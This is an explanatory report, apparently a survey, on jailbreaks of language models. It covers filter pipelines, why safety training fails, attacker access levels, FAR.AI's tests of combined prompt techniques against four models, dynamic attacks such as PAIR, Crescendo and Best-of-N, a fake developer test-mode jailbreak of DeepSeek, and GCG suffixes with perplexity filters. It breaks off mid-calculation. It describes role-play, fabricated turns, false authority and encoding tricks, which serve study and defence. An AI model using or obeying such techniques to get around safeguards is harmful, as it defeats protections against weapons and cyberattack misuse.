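# Jailbreak Attacks on Language Models: Changed Prompts, Their Detection, and Attacks on Model Internals

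## What a jailbreak is and what an attacker can reach

A jailbreak is a technique that makes a language model produce content its developer tried to prevent by training the model to refuse or by placing filters around it. The word became common soon after the release of ChatGPT, when users shared prompts on social media that got the chatbot to give answers it normally withheld. Researchers have since found that they can also alter the numbers inside a model and then get such content by asking plainly. An attacker's access to the model limits which of these methods they can use, and it affects how likely the deployer, meaning whoever offers the model to users, is to notice.

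A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again. The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. The intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular text are called activations.

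NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual order of training in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of internet text. They then train it further, or fine-tune it, on a much smaller set of good answers, and after that use reinforcement learning to favour the kinds of reply that human raters preferred. Safety training happens in these later stages and teaches the model to refuse certain requests while still helping with the rest. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, requires them to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safe alternative answer (OpenAI, 2025).

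The user's latest message is only part of what the model receives. Developers usually put a system prompt in front of it, with standing instructions such as "you are a helpful financial assistant". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists the other layers that an attack can manipulate: earlier turns, tool definitions and results, and follow-up messages sent after the first reply. All of it reaches the model as tokens. OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority, with some hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, but the model has to learn that ranking. NIST traces many of these systems' weaknesses to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. In a jailbreak, the attacker is normally the user. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, but a third party hides the instructions in, say, a web page, so that the model acts against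 the user who asked it to read the page.

### The pipeline and its success condition

Few commercial services rely on refusals alone. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, describe the typical arrangement as a model between two safety filters. An input filter inspects the prompt and either passes it on or blocks it. The model writes a reply, and an output filter inspects that reply before the user sees it. Write P for the prompt, M(P) for the model's reply and G for the harmful goal. Let F be a filter that returns 1 when it flags a text and 0 when it does not, and J a judge that returns 1 when the reply fulfils the goal. A jailbreak of the whole pipeline then succeeds only if

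F(P) = 0, F(M(P)) = 0 and J(G, M(P)) = 1.

An attack can therefore fail at the input filter, the model, or the output filter. The output filter may block the answer even if the prompt overcomes the model's training, and a prompt can pass both filters but get only a refusal from the model. Xin and colleagues proposed the condition because earlier evaluations had mostly tested the model alone, which overstates what an attacker would get from a service with filters.

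Live services are more complicated than the formula. When OpenAI described its preparations for the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it listed trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection after the fact. For the earlier GPT-5.6, it also described checks that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it, and automated systems that look for patterns across several conversations. An attacker may therefore meet all three conditions once and still lose the account a day later.

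### Why safety training fails

The standard explanation dates from 2023. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and stay safe. An attacker looks for a request that makes these goals conflict. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A reader asks who the murderer is and adds that the reply must open with cheerful agreement. The model complies with the instruction about the opening because it is harmless, and training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions. It then has to continue from a yes, and in the internet text it learned from, a refusal rarely follows a yes. Wei and colleagues tested whether the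 agreement was responsible for the harmful answers they got from GPT-4, and found that the model stopped giving them when a neutral greeting replaced the agreement.

Mismatched generalisation occurs because general training covers almost everything people write, while safety training covers far less. The same reader might put the question in Morse code. The chatbot can read Morse because its general training included examples from the internet, but it may not refuse to reveal the ending because its safety examples were all in ordinary sentences. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, a standard way of writing binary data as text.

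*Jailbroken* tested attacks built on both ideas against GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and other models. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures. Those models are now obsolete, but NIST still sorts manual jailbreaks under the same two headings. *Jailbroken* offers its explanation as a hypothesis, supported mainly by the success of the attacks it suggests. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses mismatched generalisation to predict that techniques a model withstands one at a time may succeed when combined, because the combination is less like anything in the safety training.

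Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because scale does not resolve a conflict between training objectives and may widen the gap between what a model can understand and what its safety training covers. They called for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. Later experience mostly supports their view. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on two years of testing with leading developers, Davies reported real gains in robustness but attributed them more to effort and investment than to smarter models. The team had still jailbroken every model it tried. OpenAI likewise attributed the greater resistance of GPT-6 Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, to new safety-training techniques.

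Both causes apply to an unmodified model. An attacker who can change the model's weights does not need a conflict between objectives or a gap in the training data to jailbreak it.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts testing techniques by the access each one needs. The list is meant for auditors but also applies to attackers. NIST also separates what attackers know about a system from what they control. The table below follows that split, from the least access to the most.

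| Access | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The replies | The content sent to the model |
| Token probabilities | The replies, and how likely the model found various tokens | The same content, and on some services the settings for picking tokens |
| Fine-tuning service | The replies of the retrained model | The weights, indirectly, through training examples |
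| Serving software | Whatever the model computes while it runs | How the software builds the prompt, picks tokens and handles activations |
| Full weights | Everything in the model | Everything in the model, permanently |

Prompt-only access, usually called black-box access, varies a good deal. Wei and colleagues limited their attackers to a chat window, where they could not change the system prompt or the message history. Timm and colleagues let attackers change both, including by inventing earlier turns in which the model appears to have complied. Developers who build on a model through its API commonly have this wider access.

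Token probabilities give the attacker more detailed information than the response text alone. Two versions of a prompt can produce the same refusal, but the attacker can see from the probabilities that one made refusal slightly less likely, and an automated search can use that difference to choose further changes. NIST lists withholding token probabilities as a possible defence, though legitimate users lose them too.

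Fine-tuning services don't fit a simple ranking of access levels. The customer uploads examples and the provider trains a copy of the model on them, so the customer changes the weights without seeing them. A researcher who may inspect a model's weights but not alter the deployed copy has more knowledge of the model but less control over it.

The serving software is the program that loads the weights, assembles the prompt and picks each token. Whoever controls it can set the first words of a reply or change the activations partway through the computation. On a commercial service, that is normally the provider's staff or an intruder. Casper and colleagues describe a related arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any process on a model without being able to copy its parameters.

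Access to a model's full weights removes the remaining limits on an attacker. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so every user has this access from the day of release. Users also control the serving software and decide whether any filter runs.

### Two meanings of "white-box"

Security researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker can see inside the system. For language models the label covers two very different activities.

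An attacker who can read a model's internals can use them to write a better prompt. The attacker computes gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would change the output, and uses them to find a string of characters that makes the model unlikely to refuse. The resulting attack is only text and leaves the internals unchanged. NIST notes that such strings can transfer to other models, so an attacker can find one using an open-weight model and then try it on a closed service that accepts only text.

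The other way to jailbreak a model is to change its internals. The attacker suppresses the activations that lead to refusal or fine-tunes the weights until the model no longer refuses, and then types the harmful request in plain words.

This report separates prompt attacks from internal attacks, which target the model's internals, because the two leave different traces. A prompt attack has to put something unusual into the input, even if only an odd framing, and a filter can look for it. An internal attack lets the attacker make the harmful request plainly. A filter that looks for harmful subject matter may still flag that request, and may do so more easily than a disguised one, but only where a deployer runs the filter, and nobody does so on the attacker's own computer.

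Surveys often group attacks on the input with attacks on the model. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies gradient-based prompts, manipulation of token probabilities and fine-tuning as white-box attacks, and treats them as three steps in one hierarchy of influence. Its overview table, however, has a separate column for the part of the system under attack, which lists the best-known gradient method as an attack on the input and fine-tuning as an attack on the model.

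Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a review of 272 studies, also use "white-box" for both activities, but make the distinction clearer by dividing it into model modification and prompt optimisation. However, they class attacks on decoding, the step that picks each token, as black-box, with a note that these need some extra access, while Wu and colleagues class closely related methods as white-box. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in another *SoK*, use the term more narrowly. Their white-box attacker has full access to the internals but uses it only to optimise prompts, since their threat model rules out fine-tuning. Saying that a model "resisted white-box attacks" would therefore refer only to prompt optimisation in Xu, Hu and colleagues' scheme, but would also include resistance to retraining in Wu and colleagues'.

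### How studies measure attacks and filters

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Researchers may compute it for the model alone or for the whole pipeline, and the two figures can differ greatly.

A filter's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, which researchers can calculate separately for prompts and for replies. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic it flags by mistake. Because attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate can be a serious burden. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, 100 of them attacks, and its filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 95 attacks but also flags about 10,000 harmless messages, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged messages is an attack.

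Xin and colleagues add a pass rate, the share of attack attempts that neither filter flags. It is easy to misread because it doesn't measure whether the reply was harmful. An attack that the model refuses every time could have a very high pass rate, since a refusal contains nothing for the output filter to flag.

The judge is a weak point in measuring the attack success rate. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not score its quality. Xu and colleagues have the judge compare the reply with the original harmful request, because the disguised prompt may look nothing like that request. When Hong and colleagues had identical outputs judged again, the measured success rate changed with the description of the harmful behaviour they gave the judge. They also found that a low rate can mean the model was unable to carry out a scrambled request, rather than that it was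 safe. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that the measured strength of defences also depends on how a study defines and detects success. The 96% figure from 2023 is therefore not comparable with one from a study that demands accurate, usable instructions.

A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Davies likens it to a recipe that reliably yields harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges a dangerous project would take, rather than a single toxic remark. Each study sets its own threshold for what counts as universal. Timm and colleagues require an attack success rate above 75% in at least one of the domains they test, so they would not count a technique that worked on 70% of requests in every domain, although it might still be useful to an attacker.

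## Prompt techniques tested on four leading models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, tested one collection of prompt attacks on four companies' leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues ran the test through each company's API, so every attack had to get past the company's filters as well as the model's safety training. Random combinations of known techniques were enough to produce universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini, but nothing in the collection worked reliably on Claude or GPT. The collection is also a good survey of prompt attacks, because the team took most of it from research papers, code repositories, and the forums and chat servers where people trade jailbreaks.

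### Building an attack from parts

The team broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, which it calls primitives. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can each work as an attack alone. Another 21 are augmentations, which add something around the request, such as a persona or a claim of authority. The 17 transforms change the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into a picture. The last six are follow-ups, fixed messages the attacker sends after the model's first reply, usually to ask for more detail.

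An attack consists of one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transform and an optional follow-up. The team allowed only one transform because chaining several tended to produce prompts that the models could not read. Even with that limit, more than 100 million combinations are possible.

Few of the blocks are copied from prompts found online. Providers patch the exact wording of widely circulated jailbreaks, so the team kept each one's mechanism and wrote new text for it.

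### What each family changes and what trace it leaves

Most of the blocks belong to a few families. The chatbot that must never reveal the ending of a detective novel can illustrate them.

**Role-play and fiction.** The attacker wraps the request in a story or gives the model a character to play. The reader might ask for a scene in which two retired policemen discuss the case and name the murderer. The attacker usually does this in the user message, but a persona can also go in the system prompt, which models are trained to give more weight than user messages. Training also rewards a model for writing good fiction, so the request creates the conflict between objectives that Wei and colleagues described. The story frame is easy to detect, but novelists and game players write similar prompts, so a filter that flagged every story would catch too many harmless requests to be useful. A filter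 works better if it looks for the forbidden subject, which often remains readable in the prompt, or for the forbidden content in the reply.

**Document and code completion.** The attacker presents the request as a gap in a text for the model to fill. One of FAR.AI's core strategies uses an invented technical handbook in which the earlier chapters establish the subject and tone, and part of a later chapter is missing. For the novel, the text could be a study guide missing only the paragraph on the final chapter. Developers first train a model to continue documents, and a half-finished document contains no question for the model to decline. The user message is longer and more structured than a normal chat message, but so are messages from people who use a model for office work or programming.

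**False authority.** The reader claims to be the publisher's editor, or quotes an invented policy that allows spoilers. The claim can go in the user message, the system prompt or a tool result, which models sometimes treat as more authoritative than the user. It can work because developers train models to give some people more latitude, and a model cannot check who is typing. The deployer often can, because it knows which account sent the message and which policies it actually wrote. It can check less on an API, where the customer writes the system prompt.

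**Encoding and translation.** The attacker disguises a request with a cipher, look-alike letters, another language or an image. The Morse code example in the previous section belongs to this family, which relies on mismatched generalisation. A disguise can also get past a filter that is worse than the model at interpreting the text. Most encodings are easy to spot because normal users don't type blocks of scrambled characters, but a translation into a common language doesn't stand out. Timm and colleagues recommend filters that can decode common schemes and read text inside images. Because the reply may be encoded too, they also suggest monitoring the model's reasoning, where signs of compliance can appear before the answer is encoded.

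**Fabricated earlier turns.** Many chat APIs have the customer send the whole conversation with each new message, so the customer can make up the assistant's earlier replies. The reader could submit a transcript in which the chatbot has already given away the endings of five other novels. A model tends to continue patterns in its input, in this case a pattern of compliance. An input filter can see the invented answers only if it reads the conversation history as well as the latest message. A deployer that stores the model's replies can also check whether the model wrote those answers.

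### Attacks that search, escalate or repeat

FAR.AI left out what it calls dynamic attacks, in which the attacker queries the target repeatedly and changes the prompt according to the response. A prompt that another model rewrites once, without seeing the target's reply, still counts as static. Dynamic attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but FAR.AI excluded them to limit costs, since each needs its own search against a live service and the team wanted to try many attacks on hundreds of requests. Excluding dynamic attacks also ruled out GCG, the best-known gradient-based attack.

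The best-known dynamic attacks that need only a chat window date from 2023 and 2024. In 2023 Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). One language model writes a jailbreak and sends it to the target, and a judge model scores the reply. The attacking model then uses the reply and the score to write an improved version. Against the models of the time, this often worked within twenty queries. Later that year Mehrotra and colleagues extended PAIR in TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). Their attacking model writes several revisions at each step, discards any that have drifted off topic, sends the rest, and continues from the versions that score best.

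Such a search produces a prompt in ordinary persuasive prose, often a role-play or an appeal to authority, so the prompt is about as hard to detect as one written by hand. The search itself is easier to detect because it produces a run of refused requests on the same subject from one account. An attacker can avoid this by running the search on a different model and hoping the prompt also works on the target.

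Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan published in 2024, spreads the attack over a conversation. The reader would begin with the history of detective fiction, then ask which characters in the novel had a motive, and then ask the chatbot to expand on its own remark about the gardener. Each message refers to something the model has already written, which makes the next step seem small. Each message also looks harmless, so a filter that judges messages one at a time has little to detect.

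Many-shot prompting, described by Anil and colleagues in 2024, extends fabricated turns to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. It became possible once models could accept very long inputs. The success rate rose steadily with the number of examples. FAR.AI's rule against dynamic attacks doesn't exclude such a prompt, because its text is fixed. However, the building blocks that Timm and colleagues describe include only a version with a few examples. A many-shot prompt is costly to send, and a filter can recognise it relatively easily because it contains the harmful exchanges in full.

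Best-of-N, from Hughes and colleagues in 2024, requires the least ingenuity. The attacker sends the same request many times with random changes to capitals and letter order, and stops when one version works. Unlike PAIR, it doesn't use failed attempts to improve later ones. Because a model's replies vary randomly, a request with even a small chance of success will probably work after enough attempts. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the method succeeded on 89% of a set of harmful requests to GPT-4o, then a leading model. The large number of near-identical requests is a sign of the attack.

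### The design of the FAR.AI test

The team prepared 1,500 combinations. It drew 1,000 at random. One experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500, choosing personas, encodings and follow-ups that had worked before but not tuning them to any of the models. Each set covered the 23 core strategies roughly evenly.

The team used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions with no obvious innocent use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half stated a harmful aim more openly. As a baseline, the team put every request to each model ten times in plain words. Claude Fable 5 never complied, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied with one request at least once, and Grok 4.5 complied with 15 at least once. The models' compliance under attack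 was therefore almost entirely due to the attacks.

Trying every combination on every request and model would have taken more than two million runs, so the team tested them in three stages. A combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones. The team tested the combinations that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the domain, and called a combination universal for that model and domain if it succeeded on at least 54, or 75%.

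Timm and colleagues screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level of reasoning effort, which tends to make a model easier to jailbreak than a high level, so an unusually protective setting does not explain these two models' results. It is less clear how some of the prompts were delivered. The team describes each run as a single user message with optional follow-ups, but their building blocks include system-prompt personas and invented turns in the message history. If that description is exact, the personas and turns reached the models inside the user message, where they would probably have less influence.

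An automated judge scored each reply for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contained. The team checked the judge against 600 replies that people had labelled. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the published counts are more likely to be too low than too high. If the misses fell evenly, an attack that worked every time would score only about 76%, just above the 75% threshold. In biology, where the judge missed a third of real successes, the same attack would average 67% and fall below the threshold. The misses can't be quite that even, because the expert combinations produced ten universal biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, a count of zero in biology deserves more caution than a zero elsewhere.

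### Results

The counts below cover combinations that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
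| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert set was half the size of the random one, so comparing raw counts understates how much experience mattered. On Grok, 77% of the expert combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. The red-teamer mostly used a few blocks that each raised the success rate, while the random set included many that did nothing or made the attack worse. An attacker who already knows which blocks work barely needs to search for a jailbreak on these models. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

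Random and expert attacks nevertheless tended to succeed on the same combinations of domain and model. Across the ten combinations for Grok and Gemini, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently and did not uncover new ones. Developers can therefore find a model's weak domains with a low-effort random search.

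The baseline runs may partly explain why the models differed. The next table shows how often each service blocked the plain technical requests before the model generated anything.

| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 39% | 3% | 3% | 100% |
| Biological weapons | 81% | 97% | 81% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 3% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
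| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 6% | 100% |
| Cyberattacks | 0% | 0% | 81% | 100% |

Anthropic's filters blocked every one of these requests, so we can learn almost nothing from the baseline about how Claude Fable 5 itself would have answered. OpenAI blocked most requests in biology and cyber but few in the other domains, where GPT-5.6 Sol's training or later checks must have stopped more of them. Google and SpaceXAI filtered heavily in biology but little elsewhere. Biology is also the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak for either of their models. This is most likely because the filters that caught the plain requests also caught the disguised ones, though the judge's poor record in biology may have contributed. In chemistry, SpaceXAI blocked 39% of plain requests, but the attacks on Grok still succeeded.

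The leaderboard has no column for harmless requests, so a service that refused to discuss chemistry at all would get a perfect score in that domain despite being useless to chemistry students. The safety index that Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced in December tests models on both harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. Its score combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. One of its five component tests checks whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques.

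### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages that FAR.AI calculated by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply totals of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it.

Timm and colleagues estimate that attacker's costs separately. Their imagined attacker takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, and drops it if fewer than half succeed. A survivor goes through a longer test of 103 requests, enough to be reasonably sure that it clears the 75% bar. The expected cost is

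C = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R.

Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the average chance that a combination passes the short test. The bracket is the average number of attempts per combination. V is the number of combinations in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker has to try about V/W combinations. If 20 in 1,000 would pass, that is about 50. R is at least 1 and rises when the successful combinations are minor variations on one idea.

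The last factor is open to question. Someone drawing at random from this pool will find a success just as quickly whether or not the successes resemble one another. The correction makes more sense as an allowance for attackers who start from a different pool and may not have the one idea that works.

By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. The models rank in the same order whichever method and settings the team uses, but the order of the domains changes. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24 on the simple average. Under the second method, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains with an estimate, at $206. The announcement also says $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information out of Grok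 in every domain. This goes further than the technical results, because $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and no jailbreak was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

When a search finds nothing, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so the team uses a statistical bound instead. If a share p of all possible combinations were universal, the chance of missing all of them in n random draws would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p is greater than about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, the team can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about three combinations in a thousand are universal. Setting W to 3 gives the figure of $14,200.

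The bound is on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend much less. It covers only random draws from FAR.AI's building blocks, so it doesn't show what a different method would cost. It also can't be used to compare the models that resisted the attacks. The figure is $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, because it depends on how long the team searched. A longer search that also found nothing would have raised the figure for the same models.

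### What adaptive testers found in GPT-5.6

Other testers had spent weeks attacking GPT-5.6 before FAR.AI tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the model's general release on July 9, reports several rounds of testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute reported each jailbreak it found, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and the institute tried again. It found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model looked for software vulnerabilities and developed exploits for them. Jailbreaking did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive cybersecurity.

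FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13 and found no jailbreaks. This does not contradict the institute's result, because the tests differed in several ways. The institute's staff could revise an attack after it failed, whereas FAR.AI used fixed combinations. OpenAI also gave the institute information that real attackers don't have: the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and real-time access to what its classifiers flagged. By the time of FAR.AI's test, OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute had reported, though the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

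The comparison can't separate the effect of adaptation from that of inside access, but GPT-5.5 is a second example. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it with its combinations either. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's expert red-teamers found one that obtained prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model worked over many turns. FAR.AI's test had no such tasks, since it scored text replies and didn't test the models as agents.

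According to OpenAI, universal jailbreaks matter for cyberattacks in particular because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of turns. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can use it throughout instead of finding a new one for each turn, which would soon take too much effort.

OpenAI's own search for universal jailbreaks shows that much of the protection came from outside the model. The company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU hours on Nvidia's A100 chip for automated attacks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack overcame the model's refusals and barely reduced its abilities. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0% at first and zero after OpenAI made changes in response. In a separate test of the model alone,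 against attackers who adapted and escalated over a conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5.

For attackers who adapt, expert time is a more natural measure of effort than API fees. Davies, of the institute, reported that jailbreaking models took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours. The longer time for biological misuse is consistent with FAR.AI's finding that biology was the best-defended domain. The increase over six months shows real progress, but a skilled person could still get through the stronger defences in a working day.

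FAR.AI calls its test a minimal standard, which a developer can meet with defences that its competitors already use, and does not present a score of zero as proof of security. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) had likewise argued in June that a defence which holds only against a known set of fixed attacks is not robust enough for a frontier model. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a failure shows that an attacker can succeed without adapting the attack.

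### An older jailbreak on a new model

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did worse than any of the four. In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine reported that it refused every harmful request when they asked plainly. But each of the three attacks they tried through DeepSeek's official API succeeded on more than 99% of the requests overall.

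In the simplest attack, the attacker pretended that the model was in a developer's test mode with no restrictions. Someone had posted this attack on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request to the new model and took the attacker about 15 minutes. In the second, the attacker made up a privileged identity for the user. This attack took 45 minutes to develop and required access to both the system prompt and the user message. The third took two and a half hours. The attacker used an API feature that lets the customer write the beginning of the model's reply, and inserted a fake safety assessment approving the request.

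Providers generally patch jailbreaks once they become well known, but the first attack is an exception. DeepSeek could still block that prompt on its own service, but it cannot update the copies of the model that people have downloaded. The model's perfect refusal rate on plain requests also did not predict how it would behave under the mildest pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern in July, when it complied with only one of 360 plain requests but was vulnerable to 231 universal jailbreaks.

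Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding after it was jailbroken. For the July test, FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft many of the harmful requests and to produce the sample answers behind the scoring guides. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the replies they obtained from the four leading models were accurate, so their results show that the models tried to help, but not how good the help was.

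### Results for newer models

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, keeps a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes jailbreak results from November 2026 for several of them. The chance that a single attack of one or several turns would succeed against GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon it was 5.7% and 6.2%. Google's model was again easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's, although the figures are not comparable with FAR.AI's because FAR.AI counted how many techniques work on most requests in a domain.

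A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries at getting chemical weapons content from GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 12 from Gemini 4 Neon. In practice they are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and deployers may suspend their accounts. Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people adapt their attacks as they go. In its late November contest, success rates per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

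## Optimised suffixes and the perplexity filter

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known attack that FAR.AI left out, is also the clearest example of a jailbreak that a filter can recognise from the text alone. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), when people still wrote most jailbreaks by hand and had little success automating them. The attacker states the harmful request plainly and adds a suffix, a string of tokens that a program has chosen to make the model comply.

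### What GCG optimises

GCG relies on the effect that Wei and colleagues described: a model that opens with agreement usually goes on to answer. The program therefore looks for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening as likely as possible. Write x for the whole prompt, including the suffix, and y for the opening. The program tries to minimise the loss

L(x) = −log p(y | x),

which falls towards zero as the model becomes certain to begin with y. The loss covers only the opening because the rest of a harmful answer could take many forms, and because a suffix that merely produces agreement can work for many different requests.

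The search is hard because text is discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". A model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and running the model on every possible replacement at every position would take far too long. The gradient gives a quick estimate of which replacements would lower the loss. The program tries some of the promising ones, keeps the best, and repeats. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so GCG needs white-box access, but it doesn't change the weights.

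The loss doesn't reward grammar or meaning, so the suffix usually looks like noise. If a reader used GCG on the detective-novel chatbot, the message would ask plainly who the murderer is, followed by a string of word fragments and stray punctuation.

Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of the new requests for Vicuna-7B and 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, both small open-weight models.

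### Transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect

A suffix found on one model sometimes works on another. Zou and colleagues optimised several suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open-weight models, and sent them to commercial services with 388 harmful requests. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on PaLM-2, 47.9% on Claude 1, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Single short suffixes did worse, reaching at most 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4. The PaLM-2 figure is inflated because the team checked eight replies to each prompt and needed only one to be harmful.

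It is only partly clear why suffixes transfer between models. Models learn from overlapping text and acquire similar tendencies, such as continuing from an agreeable opening. Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were especially vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Optimising on several models at once also favours suffixes that don't depend on one model's quirks. In one run, transfer improved and then declined as the search continued, which suggests that the suffix had begun to overfit the source models.

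Transfer is still uneven. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested a later optimisation attack, LLM-Adaptive, on ten models released up to 2025. It succeeded on 99% of requests to DeepSeek-V3 and 95% of those to Qwen3-235B, but on 5% of those to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none of those to o1-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the team wrote prompts against one model and sent them to another, the attack succeeded 43% of the time on average, the highest rate of the 13 attacks they compared. The three receiving models were all open-weight, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the attack would transfer to a commercial service with filters.

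### Measuring how odd a text is

Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ).

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. With a probability of 1/5,000 per token, it is 5,000.

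A short suffix can disappear in the average. Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens, 36 with a probability of 1/10 and four with a probability of 1/5,000. The average negative log-probability is

(36 × log 10 + 4 × log 5,000) / 40 ≈ 2.92,

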